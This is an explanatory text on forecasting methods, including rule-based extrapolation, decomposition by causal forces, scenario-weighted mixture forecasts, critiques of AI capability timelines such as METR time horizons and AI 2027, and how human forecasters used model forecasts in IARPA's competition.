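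- If the series has moved in the same direction for at least the last six years, move 10 points from the straight line to the two smoothing methods.
- If the last observation is unusual, replace it with the average of that observation and the forecast that the rules would have made for it a year earlier.

The last of these rules had a large effect on a forecast of General Motors' sales from 1970. Collopy and Armstrong noticed a drop in the final year and coded it as unusual. They later learned that a strike had cost the company 20% of its annual sales.

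### Causal forces

Twenty-three of the 99 rules depend on the series' causal force, the direction in which the analyst expects known causes to push it, whatever its recent trend. *Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) defines five kinds, plus "unknown" for series whose causes are unclear or push in different directions.

| Causal force | Push if the series has been rising | Push if it has been falling | Technology example |
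|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Up | Up | Unit sales of computers, as products improve and prices fall |
| Decay | Down | Down | The cost of making a computer |
| Supporting | Up | Down | Users of a messaging app, if each person who joins or leaves leads friends to do the same |
| Opposing | Down | Up | A chip maker's unsold stock, which managers reduce when it is high and rebuild when it is low |
| Regressing | Toward a known average | Toward a known average | A wind farm's yearly output, which varies with the weather |
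| Unknown | Unclear | Unclear | The price of lithium, if battery demand pushes it up and new mines push it down |

The computer examples come from Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, a handbook chapter that reviews the method. They say that an expert can code the causal force of a series in less than a minute, but that the choice can change the forecast greatly. For example, they coded the force as growth when they forecast the volume of mail sent by the US Congress. If a new rule in 1976 had made members pay for their own mail, the force would have become decay, and the forecast would have been far lower.

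Ordinary trend extrapolation treats every force as supporting, because it assumes that the past trend will continue. Of the 79 series that Armstrong and Collopy could classify, none clearly had a supporting force.

### Trends that run against their causes

A contrary series is one whose recent trend runs opposite to the direction expected from its causes. Suppose a lithium shortage has raised battery prices for two years while factories have kept getting more efficient. The causal force is decay, meaning prices are expected to fall, but the recent trend is upward.

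The 1992 rules only weaken a contrary trend. If both the recent and long-term trends are contrary, the long-range model damps the trend by at least 10% a year, which leaves at most 59% of it at the six-year horizon. In 1993 Armstrong and Collopy tested a simpler rule that drops a contrary trend and forecasts no change. They compared no-change forecasts with Holt's method on contrary series from a large forecasting competition and four other datasets. The table gives the median percentage errors. "Long range" means six years, or 18 quarters for the US Navy data.

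| Contrary series | One period ahead, Holt's | One period ahead, no change | Long range, Holt's | Long range, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting competition | 8.3% | 6.8% | 19.9% | 11.9% |
| Epidemics in China | 27.7% | 25.0% | 133.0% | 71.8% |
| Product sales | 9.3% | 7.6% | 28.1% | 18.0% |
| US Navy personnel | 4.0% | 3.2% | 20.1% | 12.8% |
| Other economic and population series | 5.5% | 4.4% | 35.6% | 16.2% |

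The no-change forecast was better in every comparison where the trend conflicted with the causes. But when the trend agreed with the causes, Holt's method had only about half the error of the no-change forecast, so dropping every trend would be a mistake.

This evidence for the rule is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. Of the 943 one-period forecasts in the four later datasets, 809 came from the Navy and epidemic data, where nobody judged the causes case by case. Armstrong and Collopy treated every Navy forecast as contrary, and an epidemic as contrary whenever its trend was weakening. The product sales and economic series are better tests of knowledge about causes. In the competition data, the six-year result also depends on the error measure. Holt's method was about 10% better than a no-change forecast when measured by the average ratio of the two methods' errors.

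Only about a fifth of the economic series had contrary trends, so Armstrong and Collopy estimated that the rule would reduce the average error across economic series as a whole by less than 4% one year ahead and almost 9% six years ahead. The rule may apply even less often to technology, where sales usually rise and costs usually fall, as the causes would suggest.

In the battery example, where the simple rule applies, it stops the forecaster from extending the price rise but does not forecast a new fall. The full set of rules would forecast a fall if the long-term trend were still downward, because it relies mainly on the long-term trend when only the recent trend is contrary. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that outcomes for contrary series tend to fall outside the model's stated range, in the direction the causes push. A forecaster should therefore extend the battery price range downward.

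### Tests against simpler methods

Collopy and Armstrong tested all the rules together by tuning them on 36 yearly series and then forecasting 18 others. They added those 18 to the tuning data, revised the rules and forecast 36 new series, then repeated the process with another 36. Their main benchmark was an equally weighted average of several extrapolations.

Seven years later, *Rule-based Forecasting vs. Damped-trend Exponential Smoothing* (Gardner, 1999) forecast the same 90 test series with the damped-trend model alone. The table gives median percentage errors, averaged over the three test groups.

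| Method | One year ahead | Six years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.8% | 26.0% |
| Equal-weights average | 3.5% | 20.7% |
| Rule-based forecast | 3.0% | 11.9% |
| Damped trend alone | 2.8% | 14.8% |

The rules' errors were 13% lower than those of the equal-weights average one year ahead and 42% lower six years ahead. The rules had no advantage over the damped trend at one year and an advantage of about 20% at six. The six-year advantage was inconsistent, since the damped trend had a lower error in the last test group (12.8% against 14.2%). Gardner could not check whether the differences were statistically significant because he did not have the rules' errors for each series.

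Gardner had helped develop the damped trend, so he was no more neutral than Collopy and Armstrong. He also used some judgment, cutting misleading early data from 16 of the 126 series in his full sample. He concluded that it was difficult to argue that the rules were consistently more accurate than the damped trend, which was much simpler. He suggested adding the damped trend to the methods that the rules combine. In their 2001 chapter, Armstrong and colleagues agreed that it might be a useful addition and did not dispute his comparison.

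The damped trend model's forecast for General Motors was one of its worst. Sales had fallen by 10% over the six years that ended with the strike, so the model forecast a further decline, but sales then grew by 250%. Coding the strike year as unusual avoided much of this error. Collopy and Armstrong had not looked at the later data when they coded the series, but they were working about two decades after the strike and may have remembered roughly what happened next to such a famous company.

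To measure how much the causal forces contributed, Armstrong and Collopy reran the rules on 104 series with every force set to "unknown". The median six-year error was 19.6% for the equal-weights average, 14.3% for the rules without causal forces and 12.5% for the rules with them. About three quarters of the improvement over equal weights came from the other rules. That share is uncertain because they had already tuned the rules on most of these series. On another 22 series, whose forces they could not identify, the rules were no more accurate than equal weights.

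Using causal forces improved forecasts only when the forces were clear. It cut the six-year error by 14% on the 79 clear series. On the 25 series where the coders disagreed or were unsure, it raised the error by about 7%, though this difference was not statistically significant. An analyst who hesitates between two forces should therefore enter "unknown".

### Automating the rules

Coding a series by hand took two people five to eight minutes each. In *Automatic Identification of Time-Series Features for Rule-based Forecasting*, Adya, Collopy and Kennedy describe this work as expensive and only modestly reliable. They wrote procedures to detect six of the features automatically, including outliers and sudden shifts in level. Armstrong and colleagues report that automatic detection reduced accuracy only slightly on 122 of the original series.

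They also entered a simplified system of 64 rules in a later competition with 3,003 series. They assumed no knowledge of the causes, so the test covered only the rules about patterns in the data. On yearly series, the rules were substantially more accurate than no change and equal weights. On quarterly, monthly and other short-period series, the rules were no more accurate than equal weights.

In 1996, Vokurka, Flores and Pearce built a different automated system that chose among several methods, including the damped trend. Gardner found that the damped trend alone was more accurate than this system over all 126 series, at every range from one to six years. Part of the difference arose because he minimized absolute errors when fitting the model, while their system minimized squared errors.

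Armstrong later worked with Green and Graefe on a broader "Golden Rule" that forecasters should be conservative, with a checklist of 28 guidelines. The commentary *Is there a golden rule* accepts the main ideas but argues that forecasters should not apply such rules without looking at the data. It includes a regression model that became less accurate when forecasters followed the conservative advice. In reply, *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015) argues that the critics had not challenged the logic or the evidence, and estimates that violating a single guideline is likely to increase error by 44%. That figure is an average over many kinds of forecasts, so it cannot settle whether to flatten the trend of a technology that doubles every year.

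### Splitting a series by its causes

Some series have causes that push in opposite directions. Deaths on UK roads, for example, rise as people drive more and fall as cars and roads become safer. A forecaster can separate the two by writing

deaths = distance driven × deaths per unit of distance

The first part has a growth force and the second has a decay force. The forecaster extrapolates each part and multiplies the results, a method called decomposition by causal forces.

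Multiplication also compounds mistakes. If both parts are 20% too high, the total is 44% too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Collopy and Armstrong therefore first tested whether they could forecast the parts as well as the total. Armstrong and colleagues report that, for UK road deaths, injuries and accidents, splitting reduced the error by 16% in the 150 forecasts where the test favored it and increased the error by 42% in the 75 where it did not. If the two groups were about equally hard to forecast, always splitting would have been slightly worse than never splitting.

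In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005) tried the method on 12 yearly series, including personal computer sales, airline revenues and cigarette production. Splitting the series cut the median error by more than half in the nine that fully or partly met the paper's conditions for it, and made little difference in the other three.

The same method can be tried on the computation that a company uses to train its largest AI model:

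training computation = spending × computation per dollar

Suppose spending is $1 billion and has doubled every year, while computation per dollar has grown by 40% a year. Total computation has therefore grown 2.8-fold a year, and extending that trend gives 172-fold growth over the next five years.

The analyst now considers the causes of each part. Competition between AI companies increases spending, and orders already placed will account for two more doublings. After that, the analyst expects lenders to limit growth to 25% a year. Better chips increase computation per dollar, and the analyst knows of no reason for that to slow.

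| | Past growth per year | Expected growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2-fold | 2-fold for two years, then 1.25-fold | 7.8-fold |
| Computation per dollar | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 5.4-fold |
| Total computation | 2.8-fold | | 42-fold |

The forecast for the total falls from 172-fold to 42-fold growth, entirely because the analyst expects spending to grow more slowly than in the past. Extending both parts at their past rates would have given 172-fold again. Splitting the total makes the expectation about spending easier to check. The original trend line implies spending of $32 billion in year five and the new forecast implies $7.8 billion, and a colleague can compare both figures with what the company could raise.

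If the analyst is wrong and spending keeps doubling, the new forecast will be too low by a factor of about four. Forecasters can easily be wrong about spending, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely with Epoch AI about it.

The two parts may not be independent either. If AI companies rush to buy chips, spending rises but so do chip prices, which lowers computation per dollar. An analyst who misses the rush will forecast too little spending and too much computation per dollar, and the errors will partly cancel. A temporary fall in computation per dollar would also be a contrary trend, which the analyst should not extend.

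The evidence for decomposition applies only loosely to this example. *Decomposition by causal forces*, another version of the study's abstract, lists as one condition that the parts' causes imply trends in different directions, but here both parts are rising. An analyst could replace computation per dollar with dollars per unit of computation, which is falling, but the forecast would be the same. The reason for splitting the total is that one source of growth may end before the other. The analyst can test whether splitting helps by forecasting the total with and without it on held-out data. If the record is too short for this test, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum suggest comparing how variable the parts and the total have been.

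### How far the rules apply to fast-growing technology

The coding is subjective. In the last test group of 36 series, Collopy and Armstrong agreed on 81% of the causal forces and 75% of the choices between growth by a fixed amount and growth by a percentage. Two coauthors with shared experience probably agree more often than two strangers would, and Collopy and Armstrong had not shown that other people could reproduce their coding.

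A coder's choice matters more when growth is fast. Suppose the logarithm of a series has risen in nearly a straight line, with an *R*² of 0.98. If the coder enters "growth", the 1992 rules damp the long-range trend by about 0.3% a year and keep 98% of it at the six-year horizon. If the coder enters "unknown", the rules damp it by 5.7% a year and keep 75%. For a series that has doubled every year, that one word makes a large difference to the forecast. Several people should therefore code the series separately before any of them sees the forecast.

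Collopy and Armstrong also tuned the rules on slow-moving data. The no-change forecast had a median error of 26% after six years, so a typical rising series in their tests grew by only about 5% a year. A few rules applied so rarely that Collopy and Armstrong could hardly tune them. The rule for an unusual last observation, which helped with General Motors, applied to just two series. Personal computer sales are the closest thing to a fast-growing technology in any of these tests.

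Some of the advice could make forecasts of such a technology worse. In unpublished work on product sales, Armstrong and colleagues found it difficult to beat a rule that forecasts no change whenever a series has fewer than eight observations. On an AI benchmark only a few months old, that rule would anchor the forecast to the status quo. They also say that researchers had given little thought to series with an upper limit, such as test scores.

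A causal force gives only the direction of a trend. "Growth" describes both a technology that will keep doubling for ten years and one that will level off in two. In the example of the town with 10,000 homes, an analyst would have coded fibre-optic connections as growth, and the rules would have extended the doubling past the number of homes.

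## Assigning probabilities to continued growth and saturation

A forecaster who can't tell whether a technology will keep growing or level off can assign a probability to each scenario, then average the scenarios' forecast distributions using those probabilities as weights. The result is called a mixture forecast. The arithmetic is the same as for averaging two sources' probabilities, but here each weight is the chance that a scenario is the true one.

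Suppose an analyst wants to know the chance that yearly sales of home batteries in some country will pass one million within five years.

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of passing one million | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation: sales keep growing at the recent rate | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.480 |
| Slowdown: the growth rate halves | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Saturation: sales level off within two years | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
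| Total | 1.0 | | 0.557 |

The mixture forecast is about 56%, whereas an analyst who considered only the most likely scenario would have said 80%. The probabilities within the scenarios matter as much as the scenario weights. If the probability under continued growth were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the forecast would fall to 44%. Moving 0.2 of the weight from continued growth to saturation instead would lower it to 40%.

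A year later, sales have risen by 45%. The analyst estimates how probable a rise of about that size was under each scenario, which is called the scenario's likelihood. The analyst then updates the weights by multiplying each one by its scenario's likelihood and dividing each product by the sum of the products, so that the new weights add up to 1.

| Scenario | Old weight | Likelihood of the new data | Product | New weight |
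|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.82 |
| Slowdown | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.16 |
| Saturation | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.365 | 1 (before rounding) |

If the probabilities within each scenario stay the same, the forecast rises to 70%. In practice, the analyst would recalculate those probabilities too, because sales now start from a higher level and only four years remain.

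Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. With likelihoods of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4, the new weights would be 0.63, 0.28 and 0.08, hardly different from the old ones. A second good year should also change the weights less than the first, because years of fast progress tend to cluster. Its likelihood should be the chance of a good year given that the previous year was good.

### Why early data barely show the ceiling

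Early in a technology's growth, the observed data are almost equally likely under continued growth and under saturation. On a logistic curve with ceiling *K*, a quantity *y* grows at the proportional rate *r*(1 − *y*/*K*). When *y* is 5% of the ceiling, this rate is only 5% lower than at the start. It has fallen by half at the inflection point, where *y* reaches half the ceiling and the curve stops getting steeper.

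The logistic curve belongs to a larger family in which the quantity increases at the rate

*ay* + *by*²

If *b* is zero, growth is exponential. If *b* is negative, growth is logistic, with a ceiling at −*a*/*b*. If *b* is positive, growth is faster than exponential and the curve reaches infinity on a finite date. *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly treats the exponential and the logistic as successive approximations to a more general growth process. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the size and sign of *b* from the data, but *b* has almost no effect while *y* is small.

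The table shows four curves from this family that all pass through 10 in year 0 and 100 in year 5.

| Curve | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1,000 | 16.1 | 25.7 | 40.8 | 64.4 | 100 | 550 | 931 |
| Ceiling of 10,000 | 15.9 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 63.2 | 100 | 925 | 5,070 |
| Exponential | 15.8 | 25.1 | 39.8 | 63.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
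| Faster than exponential | 15.7 | 24.6 | 38.9 | 62.0 | 100 | 5,050 | Infinite after year 10.4 |

The curves differ by at most 5% during the first five years, but by year 15 one has nearly stopped growing and another has already reached infinity. A forecaster would need very precise measurements to choose between them in year 5, but METR's estimates of AI time horizons can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

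### An S-curve for AI time horizons

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and estimated its inflection point as June 6, 2025. METR had considered the same kind of curve in its original study but put the inflection point far in the future.

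The S-curve's mean squared error was about one twelfth that of METR's exponential. The comparison is biased toward the S-curve because the three researchers fitted it by minimizing squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimized errors in the horizon's logarithm. On the raw scale, the few longest horizons dominate the fit. The researchers acknowledged this problem, and also that they had scored every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

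Their second argument concerns breakthroughs. A new technology often improves quickly and then levels off, so steady growth may depend on a series of them. They modeled the horizon as a product:

horizon = base ability × (1 + contribution from reasoning)

Base ability comes from larger models and more data. Reasoning comes from training models to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026.

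When several technologies multiply each other's effects, their combined growth can hide the slowdown of each one. Suppose three technologies each double every year until they level off, one after another. Their product grows eightfold a year, then fourfold, then twofold, and then stops growing. A new technology could keep the growth rate up, but one might not arrive. On this view, someone who extends METR's trend is implicitly forecasting further breakthroughs.

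The simple S-curve failed almost immediately. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point. METR's longest measured horizon was about five hours in January 2026, so a curve that had passed its inflection point in June 2025 could not rise above about ten hours. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was very uncertain, and METR's new set of tasks had raised the figures for recent models, but the curve had predicted that growth was already slowing. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the forecast first among its examples of growth trends that people expected to flatten too soon.

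The model with two technologies held up longer because its forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026, when the model's forecast began to level off. By November there was no sign of a plateau. METR reported that AI's research skills were improving rapidly, and the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was above its earlier trend. But a defender could say that another breakthrough had arrived, which the argument allows. The argument is testable only if someone defines in advance what counts as a breakthrough and estimates how often one occurs.

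The failed forecast doesn't prove that growth will stay exponential. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to provide a rigorous forecast of their own, and the table of four curves supports their point about fragility. A version for the ICML machine learning conference has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

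Measurements could also plateau because the test has saturated. In April 2026, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted that METR's tasks would show Anthropic's Mythos to be significantly better than Claude Opus 4.5 but, because the confidence intervals were so wide, not significantly better than Opus 4.6. Only saturation of the technology should lower the forecast, so a forecaster who tracks such a series needs to distinguish it from saturation of the test.

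### How AI 2027 weighted faster growth

Other forecasters have given substantial weight to faster-than-exponential growth. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

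Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler model started with METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 15 minutes, and a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a weight of 0.45 to exponential growth, 0.45 to faster growth and 0.1 to slower growth, while Jurkovic gave them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. In the faster case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and in the slower case it took 10% more. The model produced a mixture forecast by repeatedly drawing a growth shape and a set of parameters at random.

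They disagreed widely about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. The table shows how long it would take to reach each of their median estimates with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, before the model's other adjustments.

| Shape of growth | To 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | To 10 years of work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than exponential | 29 months | 37 months |
| Exponential | 45 months | 73 months |
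| Slower than exponential | 71 months | 168 months |

Lifland's much higher requirement adds more than two years to the forecast if growth is exponential, but only eight months if growth is faster than exponential. The choice of growth curve can therefore matter more than an 80-fold disagreement about the requirement.

The model also understated the uncertainty in the starting point, which it fixed at 15 minutes in every run. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) later reported that reasonable alternative curves could as much as double the 80% horizons of recent models.

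In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticized the model at length. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, all the doublings together take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028 whatever its starting level, even one nanosecond. Lifland and Jurkovic had also treated the 10% as certain and given little reason for it.

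To show how much this choice mattered, titotal fitted two curves to METR's data. One had the same form as the model's faster curve and reached infinity by 2030. The other also grew faster than exponentially and fitted about as well, but gave a horizon of only a few months in 2030.

The critic's other main objection was to how the model handled AI speeding up AI research. The model added this speed-up to every shape of growth, so even its "exponential" case grew faster than exponentially. Run backward, the model implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

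Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied that this mismatch came from a bug, and that fixing it pushed the median date back nine months. After they made all the corrections that titotal and another critic had prompted, plus a few of their own, the median from Lifland's parameters moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

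However, they defended faster-than-exponential growth and said they should have given it a probability above 0.45. METR measures horizons in human working time. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must eventually rise faster than an exponential. They also argued that skills such as planning and correcting mistakes carry over from one long project to a longer one. They answered the nanosecond example by saying that an AI with a much shorter horizon should also start with a longer doubling time, which would delay the whole curve.

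That answers the nanosecond objection, but it doesn't establish when growth will start to accelerate. Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial for tasks that take weeks or months, and he judged the model's curve too aggressive at short horizons. The 0.45 therefore went to a single curve, though the argument supported a family of them. It would have been better to divide the weight among curves that start accelerating at different horizons, which Lifland began to do in a May 2025 update.

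### What the AI Futures Model changed

In December 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues published a new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). With Lifland's median parameters and faster-than-exponential horizon growth, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one predicted December 2031. They broke the difference of about five years down as follows:

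| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Research also requires computing power for experiments | 1 year |

The old model assumed that improvements in software do not become harder to find. The new one includes diminishing returns, so doubling the speed of research no longer doubles the rate of progress forever. Its builders say these improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. A forecaster using such a model should therefore allow for errors in its structure as well as uncertainty about its parameters.

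The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of growth. The new model's main milestone was an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the model predicted this milestone for 2029. When he replaced faster-than-exponential growth with exponential growth and kept everything else the same, the date moved to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, closer to the recent trend, exponential growth gave 2030.

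Both men then adjusted the output by hand. Central bank economists make similar adjustments by adding terms called add-factors to a model's equations, but Lifland and Kokotajlo changed the final probability distribution. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had also moved the old model's forecast later, and now thought he had been right to do so. He moved the date by which he was 90% confident from 2062 to 2085.

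Kokotajlo moved his dates back by one year and widened the range in both directions. He had to decide whether the speed-up in AI progress since 2024 was the beginning of faster-than-exponential growth or a temporary gain from using much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Companies can't keep expanding this kind of training as quickly once it takes up most of their computing power. He thought the temporary gain was more likely and expected a slowdown within a year or two.

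New data soon moved the forecasts in the other direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put both men's medians for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier, at mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. These dates were earlier than the model's output before the two men's cautious adjustments. The milestone hasn't happened, so nobody can yet score either version of the forecasts.

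By August 2026 they had added two more ways to estimate when the milestone would arrive. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) combines forecasts based on time horizons, AI company revenue and coding uplift, which is the number of times faster engineers work with AI. Each author chose how to weight the three forecasts, and all gave uplift the most weight. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but the builders of the uplift forecast found it easier to say how much uplift an automated coder would provide.

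A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. But the current uplift is very uncertain. A survey of Anthropic's staff suggested 4, which would move the date to about September 2027, while a METR study had found values as low as 1.04, which would move it to about spring 2030.

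All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because he chose the parameters for all three methods and they use the same model of computing power and research. A mistake in that model would move all three dates together.

### Where the weights can come from

Past trends offer a starting point when a forecaster knows little about the causes of growth. One rule, Lindy's law, treats a trend as likely to last about as long as it has lasted already. In the version that Astral Codex Ten uses, if a trend has lasted *T* years, the chance that it breaks within the next *s* years is

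*s*/(*T* + *s*)

If rapid AI progress began in 2019, the trend is seven years old in 2026, and the chance that it breaks within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The result depends on which trend the forecaster means. For the faster growth in METR's time horizons since 2024, *T* is about two years, so the chance of a break within the next two years is 50%. The two figures are compatible because AI progress could return to its older rate without stopping.

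Past forecasts show the risk of expecting a plateau merely because growth has been fast. Astral Codex Ten describes repeated forecasts that solar installations would level off and that falling birth rates would stabilize, while both trends continued for years. Because these examples all illustrate one kind of error, they can't show how often trends break. The same essay also describes how the airspeed record stopped rising. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets each raised it, but it then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology.

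Limits on inputs can help forecasters choose better weights, because they give a reason for a slowdown and sometimes a date. In December 2025, leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calculates that at this rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. A forecaster can therefore give almost no weight to the same growth rate continuing through the 2030s. Such a limit gives the latest date for a slowdown, but shortages of chips, electricity or investment could cause one sooner. A limit can also move if researchers find a way around it, as they have repeatedly done with shortages of training data.

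Expert opinion is a less precise guide. The latest large survey in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* put the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task at 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous survey had. The median for full automation of labor, which sounds similar, was 2116. Changes in framing alone can move the dates by 10 to 15 years. Answers that vary this much are too imprecise for a forecaster to choose between a weight of 0.1 and 0.3 for saturation. Experts would be more useful if asked about a particular limit, such as how many chips factories can produce by 2029.

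Fit to past data often can't distinguish the scenarios, though it seems the most objective basis for weighting them. A more flexible curve will usually fit better even if it forecasts worse. The LessWrong post on hyperbolic growth found that a hyperbolic curve fitted METR's data worse than an exponential did. That lowers the weight on that particular curve, but it gives little evidence about whether growth will start to accelerate later. Data that arrive after the forecaster has chosen the curves are a fairer test. One new result, for Claude Opus 4.6, distinguished the S-curve of Ge and colleagues from METR's exponential better than the two curves' fits to the earlier models had.

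A forecaster can reasonably start with how often similar trends have broken, adjust the probabilities for known limits, and then update them with new data. Experts can help at the start, mainly by identifying scenarios the forecaster has missed.

### Omitted scenarios, double counting and preferred dates

Updating can't correct for a scenario that the forecaster left out. Its weight is zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. If none of the listed scenarios fits the new data well, the calculation still divides all the weight among them. A forecaster should therefore keep some weight for "something else", with a wide range of outcomes, and look for a new scenario when all the likelihoods are low.

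AI timelines often leave out political decisions on purpose. *Timelines Forecast* assumed no slowdown by governments or companies, and since August 2026 the AI Futures forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. To estimate the overall chance of a milestone, a reader has to add the possibility of a slowdown. Suppose such a forecast gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. If the reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a political slowdown, and a 10% chance of the milestone in that case, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50%.

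Acceleration is easy to count twice. Lifland and Jurkovic used the faster growth since 2024 to shorten their doubling time from METR's seven months to 4.5. They also cited it as a reason to expect each doubling to take less time than the last. For growth from 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work, the effects are:

| Assumption | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 70 months |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 45 months |
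| First doubling in 7 months, each later one 10% faster | 45 months |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% faster | 29 months |

Either change alone removes about 25 months, and using both removes 41. They had other arguments for acceleration, so using both wasn't necessarily wrong, but the recent speed-up could justify only one of the changes. The early 2026 update also risked counting the same evidence twice. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the new models that led Kokotajlo to shorten the doubling time, and its impressive performance also led him to cut the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. Cutting the horizon was justified only if he had seen something in the model's work that METR's measurement had missed.

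A forecaster may also choose weights that produce a date they already favor. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The scenario's dates therefore add no independent support to Kokotajlo's view, though this doesn't show that anyone adjusted the model to match it. In August 2026 the AI Futures authors acknowledged that they might have subconsciously chosen parameters that favored their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland saw those of the simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

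A team can reduce this risk by having each member write down weights before anyone calculates the forecast. It should also publish the forecast for each scenario so that readers can apply their own weights. In the home battery example, a reader who thinks slowdown is as likely as continuation could give each 0.45, keep saturation at 0.1, and get 47% instead of 56%.

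## Showing model forecasts to human forecasters

Rules and scenario weights fix in advance where judgment enters a forecast. A looser approach is to show people the model's forecast and let them decide how much to rely on it. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, tested this in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, with trials in 2018 and 2019. Participants gave probabilities for outcomes mostly weeks or months away, such as the price of Brent crude oil on a certain day.

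### The 2018 trial

*Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) analyzed 48,931 forecasts on 156 questions. In the 2018 competition, some participants saw only the question, others also saw a chart of past data, and a third group saw the chart with a forecast from ARIMA, a standard model that extends a series from its own past values. The table gives the volunteers' average Brier scores, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2.

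| What the volunteers could see | Questions with a model forecast | Questions with no data to show | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Chart | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Chart and model forecast | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The model itself scored 0.39. Workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, joined partway through and scored about 0.43, whether or not they could see the model's forecasts.

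Charts appeared to help the volunteers and the model appeared to hurt them, but the chart group was about as far ahead on questions that had no chart, so most of its lead must have another cause. Beger and Ward considered whether seeing charts teaches people to think about past data on other questions too. However, volunteers who had made few forecasts did as well on questions without charts as the most active ones. A simpler explanation is that the people in the groups differed from the start, because there were few volunteers. On ten questions that they examined closely, the three groups had 8, 20 and 40 volunteers.

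The model beat every group of people on those ten questions, with a score 55% better than the groups' average. Volunteers who could see its forecasts scored 24% worse than average, so they apparently made little use of them.

Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, estimated how little. They treated each forecast as a weighted average:

forecast = α × own view + (1 − α) × model's forecast

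Abeliuk and colleagues showed volunteers the model's forecast without first asking for their own, so they inferred the volunteers' own views from the group that saw only charts. On average, volunteers gave their own view a weight (α) of 0.86 and the model's forecast a weight of 0.14. With these weights, a volunteer who would have said 60% would say about 63% after seeing a model forecast of 80%.

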